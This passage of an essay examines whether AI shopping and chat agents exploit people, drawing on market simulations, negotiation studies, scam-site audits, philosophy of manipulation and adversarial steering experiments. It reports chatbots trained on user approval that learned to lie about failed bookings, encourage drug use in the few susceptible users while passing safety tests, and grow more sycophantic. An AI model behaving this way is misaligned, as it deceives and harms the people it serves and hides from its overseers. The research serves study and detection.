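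The study simulates a market with one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent that favours products near the top of the page. The platform can rank products by quality, by what sellers pay for prominence, or by a mix of the two. It tries different rankings and keeps those that earn it more. Each seller tries different payments and descriptions and keeps those that raise its profit. Over thousands of rounds, the platform learns that it earns more by selling the top places, and sellers learn that loaded descriptions raise their profits, especially for products near the top.

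The platform and its suppliers never communicate, and neither side needs to know that the agent is biased. The study calls this collusion "vertical" because it is between a platform and its suppliers, whereas price-fixing between rivals is horizontal. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of coordination, which does not exist in this case.

The simulation measures consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. When both the platform and the sellers learned, surplus fell by 37% compared with a market where products were ranked by quality and described honestly. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by almost 10%, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers, who earned more per sale, could spend more on their descriptions. Whether the sellers' tactics did harm therefore depended on how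 the platform ranked products. People who overrode half of their agent's choices still lost 15%.

These percentages depend heavily on the simulated agent, which gives quality very little weight. Being listed first adds 1.3 points to a product's score, while being the best product rather than the worst adds about 0.1. Real agents give quality much more weight. Allouah and colleagues estimate that being in the top row affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices about as much as an extra quarter of a star in the product's rating. Tripling the weight on quality in the simulation roughly halved the extra harm that came from both sides learning together.

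The simulated platform also can't lose customers, however badly it treats them, so the model leaves out the repeat business that the optimists' argument relies on. Even the exploited agent got its owner a surplus of 0.19, compared with about 0.14 from choosing at random among the six products.

Real agents are less uniform than the simulated one, because different models have different biases. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column of the mock shop, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash even switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A platform that serves several kinds of agent has to find out which one is shopping, and to keep checking. That protection would largely disappear if most people used the same model, or if the platform supplied the agent itself. Amazon, which ranks the products on its own site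 and sells advertising there, reports that 250 million customers have used its shopping assistant, Rufus. (Whether the law obliges such an assistant to put the customer first is a separate question.)

### When agents bargain with each other

An agent could in principle protect people like the desert hiker, whose desperation gave the seller an opportunity. Hadfield and Koh recall the economist Thomas Schelling's insight that it can help to send someone else to negotiate. The best delegate is often someone less desperate for a deal, and software need not be desperate at all. But if everyone used a stubborn agent, many worthwhile deals would fall through.

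In practice, some agents have been bad at keeping their owners' secrets. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the list price, but only the buyer's agent knew its owner's budget and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. When the budget was above the list price, several of the weaker models revealed the budget and then agreed to pay more than the list price. Agents with larger budgets generally bargained less hard, so their owners paid more for the same things. A seller facing such agents wouldn't need data on its customers to charge each of them a different price.

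Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 3% for o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, their strong model, with deals in which one side used an older or smaller model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more, which would be $200 to $400 on a $20,000 car. Sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's, which is a problem for consumers because they can choose only their own agent's model.

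Anthropic's *Project Deal* later tested this with real goods. The company gave 69 employees $100 each, and Claude agents bought and sold belongings on their behalf without checking back with them. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

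The employees didn't seem to notice, and they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues in a market that Anthropic hadn't made especially competitive, so a firm whose business depends on bargaining might gain more from a better agent.

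Other recent results are more favorable for people with weaker agents. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models that ran a simulated business and negotiated with suppliers. On its scale, accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.81, and Kimi K2.6 lowest, at 0.60, so even the lowest-scoring model did better than accepting the first quote. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, found that buyers with more capable agents didn't necessarily get better deals, because capable models tended to split the gains more evenly.

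A buyer who pays $2 more because the other side bargained well has hardly been exploited. But if the seller's agent gets her agent to reveal her budget and then charges her more than the list price, it is profiting from a predictable weakness in the agent she trusted. She may not know this happened, which makes it hard for her to switch to a better agent.

### Fake shops and fake deals

Reading every contract and comparing every price does little to protect a consumer if the shop is fake. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that sells counterfeit protection to brands, asked three chatbots where to buy the products of 151 brands. The Verge published the results in November. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained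 a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned against it.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, adds that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. The chatbots therefore recommended such a site in roughly 5% of all answers. Questions about a brand's regional shops were especially likely to produce one, and Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy. "Risky" covered impostors and suspected sellers of counterfeits, but also abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could take over. The security company Netcraft used a narrower definition in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* and found links to sites that attackers controlled in 1.7% of nearly 3,000 AI answers.

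Podqi wrote the questions itself and didn't measure how many people visited the sites or lost money. It also didn't test the same questions on ordinary search engines, which show fake shops too, so we can't tell whether the chatbots made shoppers less safe. The problem may be shrinking, since the share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between Podqi's two rounds of questions.

AI agents that shop for people can themselves be fooled by fake deals. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. Only Claude Opus never bought one. Much of the protection that optimists promise may therefore depend on which agent a person uses.

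### Measuring a net gain

An agent that saves its owner $3 on each of 100 purchases saves her $300. If one of those purchases is from a fake shop that takes $200, she is still $100 ahead, but if two are, she is $100 behind. Average savings can mislead unless a trial is large enough to catch rare, expensive mistakes. The trial also has to count the mistakes people make when they shop for themselves.

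A good trial would give shoppers real money and a list of things to buy. Some would shop alone, some with an independent agent, and some with an agent supplied by the shopping platform. The researchers would add up what each group paid, including hidden charges, forgotten renewals, losses to fraud and agent fees, and would also count the time spent. To avoid counting cheap but unwanted purchases as savings, they would then explain the alternatives and ask shoppers which purchases they would reverse.

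The trial should last long enough for sellers to respond, perhaps a year, because an agent that does well on today's web pages may do worse once sellers have rewritten their descriptions for it and platforms have learned which positions it favours. If shoppers with an independent agent stayed ahead after that, the optimists would have good evidence. If only shoppers with the most expensive agents stayed ahead, the protection would be real but limited to people who could afford it.

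Researchers would also need to follow people who don't use agents, because other people's agents might raise the prices they pay, as in the hotel example. A trial could detect this by introducing agents in some towns but not others, and comparing what people without agents pay in the two groups of towns.

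## Whether software that intends nothing can exploit anyone

In the simulated market where a platform and its sellers came to profit from a shopping agent's bias, buyers ended up worse off. But nobody had told the software about the bias, so it isn't obvious that anyone exploited the buyers.

On one view, exploitation requires intent, so a deployer can exploit people but an AI agent can't, any more than a rigged set of scales can. On the rival view, software exploits people when its behaviour persists because that behaviour benefits from their weaknesses, regardless of the software's internal states. Most philosophers in this debate write about manipulation, but their arguments also apply to exploitation because they are asking whether this kind of wrong requires intent.

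### The case for requiring intent

A very tall man may intimidate a stranger just by standing near her, but he hasn't manipulated her, because he didn't intend to intimidate her. The philosopher Robert Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt to trick someone into a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Susser and colleagues write of "targeting" weak points, which also sounds deliberate.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes a case that is difficult for this view. Some A/B testing software automatically installs whichever page design sells most. The site's owner wants more sales and may never look at the winning page. If that page uses a dark pattern, nobody intended to trick the customers, but they are as badly off as if somebody had.

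Defenders of the intent view can loosen it. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it, which covers the owner who never looks at how the software does so. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the intent of the designers, the user or the product itself, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. But foreseeing harm is different from intending it, so this last suggestion drops the intent requirement in the disputed cases.

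### Asking why the behaviour persists

In *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson defend an account of manipulation that doesn't require intent. They describe its main difficulty in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* Suppose someone unintentionally makes Daniel want to get drunk and relive the start of an old relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's reasoning but hasn't manipulated him. The four philosophers are optimistic that a revised account can exclude this case and still include social-media algorithms.

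One possible revision is to consider why the behaviour exists. Whoever upset Daniel would have acted the same way if he had felt nothing, but a misleading web page selected by A/B testing is there because it misleads. Biologists similarly say that hearts are for pumping blood. Although hearts intend nothing, they persist because pumping keeps animals alive.

This view makes a chatbot's history matter a great deal, perhaps too much. Two chatbots might flatter shoppers in identical words, one because it copied the habit from novels in its training data and the other because its developer rewarded sales. Only the second would count as manipulative, though a shopper could not tell them apart. A defender can reply that this difference soon disappears. Once a shop sees that the first chatbot's flattery sells laptops and keeps it for that reason, the first chatbot counts as manipulative too.

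### Indifference to people's reasons

Klenk gave a third account in an earlier article, also titled *Online Manipulation*. On this account, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows the person any reason to. The $2,400 decoy laptop fits this account because the shop uses it to raise sales, and would use it whether or not it taught shoppers anything about laptops.

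Klenk was mainly arguing against the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In one of his examples, Zaire, a marketing expert about to turn 30, sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows precisely how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, her knowledge would mean that nobody was manipulating her. Klenk objects that this requirement puts the burden on victims to spot the trick, when the problem is what the manipulator does.

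The account covers software if "aim" means what a feature is for. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020), Klenk argued that the algorithms behind social-media feeds themselves manipulate users.

The definition risks counting far too much as manipulation. Most sellers don't care whether their pitch improves a buyer's reasoning, and Klenk accepts that generative AI might turn out to be manipulative by definition, which would make the label useless. In the earlier article he replied that manipulation isn't always wrong. That saves the definition, but calling something manipulative then no longer works as a warning. He later made a more useful suggestion, which is to compare what the software produced with what it would have produced if its task had been to show this person her reasons. A large difference suggests manipulation.

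### Four marks that researchers can look for

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), the computer scientists Carroll, Chan and colleagues look for a definition of manipulation that can be measured. They identify four features such a definition might use and find difficulties with each.

| Mark | What it asks | A way to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing people raise the system's score in training? | Trace whether its actions can affect the score by way of people's beliefs or behaviour | A system may never act on an incentive |
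| Intent | Is the behaviour part of a systematic pattern that serves the system's objective? | Change what the behaviour achieves, and see whether the system adapts | Researchers disagree on how to measure it |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how it influences them? | Ask them, or test how well they understand the system | The question itself may prompt a "yes" |
| Harm | Would they have been better off without it? | Estimate how they would have changed anyway | Choosing the comparison involves value judgements |

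Carroll and colleagues include intent in their account of manipulation because a system that is still exploring will sometimes do something covert and harmful by chance, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. They use the word in a minimal sense, without saying whether software has a mind, and they don't want it to excuse the software's designers.

An incentive to influence people is not enough to make software exploitative. For example, software that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

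Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring that the influence be covert. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Zaire fits neither description, because she knew about the adverts and resisted them, but nobody forced her to do anything.

Some researchers try to measure intent more directly. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, compares a model's private reasoning with its messages to the user. One pattern it looks for is a plan in the private reasoning to concede a minor point to lower the user's guard, followed by messages that make the concession and then return to the model's real goal. The method depends on the private reasoning being an accurate record, which is doubtful.

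### A seller gives the orders

The accounts hardly disagree about a shop that tells its chatbot to sell the $900 laptop by whatever means work. The shop wants the sale and doesn't care how the chatbot gets it. If the chatbot generates a false claim that stock is running out, the shop was at least reckless, even if it never mentioned a shortage, because its instruction allowed for that. A human assistant who made the same claim under the same order would share the blame, but with a chatbot probably only the shop is to blame, unless the developer sold the chatbot knowing that it makes false claims.

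### Software finds a bias by trial and error

Suppose software sets the length of the free trial for the app that charges $10 a month. It tries a week and a month on 1,000 people each, and keeps whichever earns more:

| Income from | Week-long trial | Month-long trial |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the app | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| People who forgot to cancel | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | $12,000 | $19,000 |

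The software chooses a month-long trial using only the totals, with no data on who forgot to cancel. To find out whether the longer trial depends on forgetfulness, the firm could email everybody a reminder before the first charge and let the software choose again. If the reminders work perfectly, the totals become $9,000 for the week-long trial and $7,000 for the month-long one, and the software switches back to a week.

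That is the test for intent in Carroll and colleagues' thin sense, and this software meets it. The software also had an incentive, and the customers lost money without noticing. On an account based on selection, the trial became exploitative when the software settled on it. On a strict intent account, nobody exploited anyone until somebody at the firm saw where the money came from. Baron's version of the intent account would also cover a manager who had good reason to suspect and chose not to look.

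Pricing software offers a parallel. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms didn't experiment enough, since forcing them to try more prices pushes prices down. If so, the high prices persist partly because the software never found anything better, and not simply because they beat the alternatives. This complicates any account based on selection, since behaviour that costs people money can survive when the search stops early.

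### Training on users' approval

Developers usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid raters, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what could happen if developers trained on those clicks instead.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

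In one setting, users wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to give it. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also emerged in models from a different family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

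At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only some did. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sound advice. The descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the result held when the researchers removed those details.

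Two percent of a million users is 20,000 people. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two of them, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none.

The safeguards were disappointing:

- Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests.
- Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, it stopped the lie about a successful booking and the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead.
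- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were the same as before.

These experiments used simulated users, so they can't show how many real people would reward bad advice. But they show that a developer who only wants to satisfy users could end up with a system that singles out the most suggestible ones.

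The written reasoning is little help in deciding whether the chatbot intended this. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when it plainly included a plan to mislead her. Williams and colleagues are rightly reluctant to take these justifications as evidence that the chatbot meant well, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

An account based on selection easily covers this case, since the system encouraged drug use because susceptible users rewarded it. Klenk's original definition works less well. It would also count the sound advice given to the other 98% as manipulative, since the system gave that advice only because it won approval. His later comparison separates the two groups. A system built to show people their reasons would have given the 98% much the same advice, but would not have told the other 2% to take drugs.

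### What later research says about flattery

Sycophancy is the everyday version of this problem: a model goes along with users when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on human preferences makes it worse. Such training first builds a scoring model from people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. If every answer that agrees with a user's mistake scores *d* points more than every answer that corrects it, their formula comes down to

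new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(*βd*),

where *β* is how hard the training pushes.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistake 20% of the time before this training. If people prefer the agreeing answer to the correction in 73% of comparisons, a standard scoring model scores it about one point higher. After training, the chatbot would agree 40% of the time with *β* = 1 and 65% with *β* = 2. A chatbot that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% even with *β* = 2. So a moderate preference among raters can make a chatbot flatter users even though nobody intended it to. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such scoring gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a decline in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term feedback.

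The proposed remedy is the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example, taking one point off every agreeing answer would keep the rate at 20% but would not remove the existing sycophancy.

Models show some sycophancy even before they are trained to be assistants. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from the raw model that has only learned to predict text to the finished assistant. They gave each one multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a wrong suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". Even the raw models shifted towards the suggestion, and they shifted further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger.

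The results were different when the user challenged a correct answer during a conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the raw models mostly kept their answer. The finished assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their most confident ones. If the user named a wrong alternative at that point, the assistants switched to it in 61% to 100% of cases. In one model family, this tendency was strongest after training on example answers, and later training on preferences reduced it. Training on preferences can therefore amplify sycophancy, but it is not the only source.

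Yao and colleagues also warn against the common practice of measuring a suggestion's influence by how many answers it changes. Finished assistants are much surer of their answers, so a suggestion in the question changes fewer of them. This can make the assistants look independent even when the suggestion influences them just as strongly. The study covers models that answer with a single letter without reasoning first.

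Agreeing with a mistaken user becomes exploitation only if somebody gains from it. A shop's chatbot would be exploiting a shopper if it dropped its correct advice as soon as she said she needed the $900 laptop, but a free homework helper that accepts a wrong date probably wouldn't be exploiting anyone.

### An assistant with several principals

In economics, a principal is the person an agent works for. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that an AI assistant may have several principals. Its user thinks it works for her, but the developer, the platform and advertisers can all shape its advice. Stocker and Lehr call these other parties "shadow principals", and expect advertisers to move some of their budgets from websites to AI development.

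Suppose an assistant ranks insurance policies by their value to the user, plus 10% of what other parties receive. Policy A is worth $100 to her and brings other parties nothing. Policy B is worth $80 to her and brings the platform a $120 commission and the developer a $100 advertising fee. B scores 80 + 12 + 10 = 102 and beats A, so she loses $20. B would score only 92 with the commission alone and 90 with the fee alone, so the platform and the advertiser can each truthfully say that their own payment wasn't enough to change the advice.

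An account of exploitation that strictly requires intent is hard to apply here, because each party may have wanted only a small advantage and none may have known about the others. Each party's share of the blame is difficult to work out, but the effect is easy to test, because removing either payment brings back policy A.

A real assistant is unlikely to contain such a simple formula. Hadfield and Koh note that even developers can't be sure what their agents are optimising, so an auditor would have to compare the advice given with and without the payments, which users can't do. Stocker and Lehr think the least sophisticated users are the most exposed, since they use the assistant unmodified, whereas people with more skill and money can build or adapt their own.

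### Blame and prevention

Blame depends on what people knew, what they could have found out, and what they did next. The firm with the free trial may be innocent when its software selects a one-month trial. If a report later shows that the extra money comes from people who forgot to cancel, keeping the trial is a person's decision. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for making systems safe even when the systems behave unpredictably, which implies that designers have a duty to check what their systems are doing.

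Prevention can start before anyone has decided who is to blame. The firm can send the reminders, an auditor can take away the payments, and a developer can test the software's effects on susceptible users separately instead of relying on an average. Changing the reward the software gets for using a weakness should also work better than trying to establish intent, because the software will otherwise find the weakness again.

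People who agreed on all these facts could still disagree about three things. One is whether the forgetful customers were wronged or merely unlucky before anyone at the firm knew. Someone who requires intent will compare the trial to a faulty boiler, which may call for compensation but not resentment. Someone who looks at selection will answer that the trial favored the software's behavior because of its effect on those customers, whereas nobody keeps a boiler because it leaks.

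Another question is how much a deployer should have to check. Requiring firms to look for every human weakness their software might use would be expensive for a corner shop, but if firms were responsible only for the weaknesses they knew about, they would benefit from not looking.

The hardest question is what counts as harm when the software changes what people want. If Zaire has a child and is glad of it, she would approve of the adverts judging by her later preferences, but not by her earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing people with how they would have changed without the system, but somebody still has to decide what "without the system" means, and whether the person Zaire would have become is the better judge.

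## Whether a machine can learn a person's weaknesses well enough to steer them

Software that chooses between a week-long free trial and a month-long one can discover that customers are forgetful by trying both on them. Testing every option stops working when the software has to plan a long series of moves. Suppose a person chooses between two options 100 times, and for each option the software must decide in advance which 25 turns will carry a reward. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) puts the number of possible plans at about 6 × 10⁴⁶, far too many to test on people.

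Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got round this by training the software on simulated people before using it on real ones. Acemoglu and colleagues' economic model assumes that a platform knows which products will attract a user. Dezfouli and colleagues showed one way software can acquire such knowledge, and measured how far the software shifted people's choices.

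### Practising on simulated people

Their method has three steps:

1. The researchers record people doing a task under ordinary conditions. They train a small neural network to predict each choice from the choices and rewards that came before it.
2. They freeze the network and use it as a stand-in for a person. A second program, the adversary, controls the rewards that the stand-in receives, and scores a point whenever the stand-in does what the researchers want. Over hundreds of thousands of training steps, it learns which rewards to give at which moments. This kind of learning from a score is called reinforcement learning.
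3. A real person takes the stand-in's place. The network now only follows along, updating its forecast after each of her choices, and the adversary uses the forecast to decide what she will receive.

In the first step, the network gives a probability for each option. The penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so the penalty is 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 1.61 for 20%. Training lowers the total penalty over everyone's choices. The network is "recurrent", meaning it carries a few numbers forward from turn to turn as a summary of what has happened so far. Dezfouli and colleagues used networks with ten units or fewer. In their earlier paper, *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), such a network predicted people's choices more accurately than baseline models did, without anybody specifying how people learn.

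The adversary has learned how people in general respond to rewards, without being given a list of biases. It starts with no information about the person it faces, such as her age or past purchases, and adjusts to her based only on what she does during the task.

### A hundred choices between two squares

In the first experiment, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. The researchers picked one square as the target before the session began, and the adversary tried to make people choose it as often as possible.

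The adversary couldn't simply reward them for doing so, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 turns. If a square still needed ten rewards with ten turns left, the adversary had to assign it one on every remaining turn.

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to existing data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest. Simulated people had chosen it more often, 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new people may have differed from the original 484.

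The adversary could steer people even though both squares had the same number of rewards, because a person sees only the reward on the square she picks. Suppose the network predicts a 90% chance that she will pick the target next. She would probably find a reward placed on the target and miss one placed on the other square. If the adversary could place all 25 of the other square's rewards at such moments, she would find only two or three of them, while someone choosing at random would find about 12.

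In simulated sessions, the adversary used several tactics based on this idea. It often began with a run of rewards on the target square. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, which saved rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it. If the player switched squares, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some players tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try at the other square. With them, the adversary put a reward on the other square one turn after the unrewarded try, when they had just left it.

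These tactics depended on what the adversary was trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards that keeps an estimate of each option's value and moves it part of the way towards each new result. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the simulated people to choose it only 58% of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55% of the time. A firm that wanted to use this method would therefore need a good model of its own customers.

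The 70% measures steering rather than harm, because a person who always picked the target would collect 25 rewards, the same number that someone who chose by coin toss every time would collect on average.

### Causing errors and winning trust

The second experiment tested self-control. People watched a series of 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, but do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape made up 10% of the series. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared, and aimed to cause as many mistakes as possible.

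This adversary received no information about the person during the task. Dezfouli and colleagues trained it using a network fitted to 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested its order on 139 others. People made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random one. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so they describe fairly careful people. The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make errors, but didn't put them all there, probably because people would then have been more alert. A psychologist might have thought of the same order, and the experiment didn't compare it with one designed by a person.

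The third experiment was a ten-round trust game in which a person played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round the investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could pass any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the trustee could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that made random repayments. They used these data to train one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. They tested the first on 209 people and the second on 155.

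The selfish adversary began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. If an investor risked only four units early on, the adversary might return nine of the 12 it received, giving her a profit of five and a reason to risk more. In the last round it returned nothing, since she would have no further chance to invest. It earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair adversary did.

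*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the software trustee's earnings from people at 273 units. That figure doesn't show whether the investors lost. An investor who never sent the trustee anything would finish with 200 units. If the trustee finished with 273, an investor who sent 15 units a round would have 227, but one who sent 12 a round would have 167. The experiment also had no human trustee trying to earn as much as possible, so it can't show whether the software was better at this than a con artist would be.

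The fair adversary used the same method to even out the two players' earnings. When an investor sent ten units, the adversary received 30 and returned roughly a third, which left each player with about 20. It repaid more than the selfish adversary did, people invested more as the rounds went on, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with either of the other trustees.

### Machine learning against human intuition

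In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to test whether mathematical models steer people better than human intuition does. It used the same two-option task, with 25 rewards for each option. Some entrants designed their reward schedules with a model of how people learn, while others relied on psychological intuition. The schedules could be fixed in advance or respond to each choice.

The simulations suggested that a model of the learner would help only if it was accurate. Simulated Q-learners chose the target 55% of the time under a schedule based on a simple hunch, which put the target's rewards first and the other option's last. They chose it 64% of the time under a fixed schedule built on the correct model, and 70% under an adaptive one. Schedules built on a different model of learning did slightly worse than the hunch, at 53% and 52%.

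More than 3,000 people then faced the competitors' schedules. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the most effective schedule came from CATIE, which models several habits, such as following recent trends and repeating the last choice. This schedule did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. Loewenstein, who ran the competition with Ohad Dan and Ori Plonsky, concluded that models of learning can be used to influence behaviour "reliably and efficiently".

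That result seems to apply only to the fixed schedules, because an adaptive entry based on intuition beat everything else. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes this program, called RaCaS. It rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, so that people feel they are working out a pattern. If they try the other option, the pattern stops until they return to the target. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's account, the idea came from colleagues who tested early versions and kept saying they had figured out the logic.

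| Schedule | Basis of the design | Adapts to the person? | Target choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Learned from data | Yes | 70% |
| RaCaS | Intuition | Yes | 69.8% |
| Best fixed schedule in the competition | Model (CATIE) | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's best fixed schedule | Intuition | No | About 64% |

The last two rows don't differ significantly. The first two rows come from separate experiments, but the task, the pay and the recruitment website were the same, so the comparison is reasonable. On this task, machine learning has done about as well as the best human ideas.

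Adapting to the person seems to matter more than where the idea came from. The RaCaS team gained about six percentage points by moving from a fixed schedule to an adaptive one, about as much as in Dan and Loewenstein's simulations. But fixed schedules, which treat everybody alike, produced about 14 of the 20 points by which the best programs beat chance, so most of the steering came from knowledge of people in general.

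These results favour the view that AI makes old methods cheaper over the view that it finds weaknesses no human could. But RaCaS depended on someone having a good idea about this particular task, and its designers then refined it through repeated testing, whereas Dezfouli and colleagues applied one method to three different tasks. A firm with thousands of products and screens would value a method it could reuse, even if an expert could match the software on any one of them.

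In the competition, people who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. People who faced the other schedules averaged between 28.6 and 30.6. RaCaS participants who split their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. RaCaS, the most successful schedule at steering choices, therefore cost people a few cents each, because they stopped checking the other option and missed the rewards there.

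### Detecting a schedule that steers

Each option gets 25 rewards under all of these schedules, so someone who only counted rewards would see nothing wrong. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes looking at users' behaviour instead.

George and colleagues fitted networks with only four units, small enough to map, to behaviour in the two-option and space-bar tasks. For each kind of event, such as choosing an option and getting nothing, they found the "fixed point", the preference a person would settle at if that event kept happening. In the two-option task, the fixed point for going unrewarded moved from log-odds of −0.24 in ordinary play to +1.11 under the adversary. If positive values favour the target, as seems likely, these correspond to a 44% and a 75% chance of choosing it. On that reading, people who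 repeatedly go unrewarded come to slightly favour the other option in ordinary play, but still favour the target after facing the adversary. That would explain how the adversary could reward the target so rarely and still steer people towards it. Another abstract for the paper adds that adversaries act on some parts of a person's decision process and leave others intact.

They propose an audit that would fit such a network to a platform's records, calculate this fixed point for each user, and flag those whose fixed point had drifted outside the normal range. They also report that a person's initial fixed point predicts how susceptible she will be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% of people who resisted had been close to indifferent at the start.

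That prediction may rest partly on measurement noise. If susceptibility means the change from the starting value, noise alone would produce some negative correlation, because people who score unusually low the first time tend to score closer to average the next. Measuring a new group twice without an adversary would show how much of the correlation is due to this. If the prediction holds up, a seller could use it to choose targets as easily as an auditor could use it to protect them.

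An audit based on drift would also raise false alarms. A diner who has found a good restaurant will go back after one bad meal without anyone manipulating her. Suppose a platform steers one user in 100, and the audit flags all of them but also 5% of the others. About five in six flagged users would be false alarms. The audit's "normal range" also has to come from people whom nobody is steering, and they may be hard to find on a platform that tests its designs on everyone.

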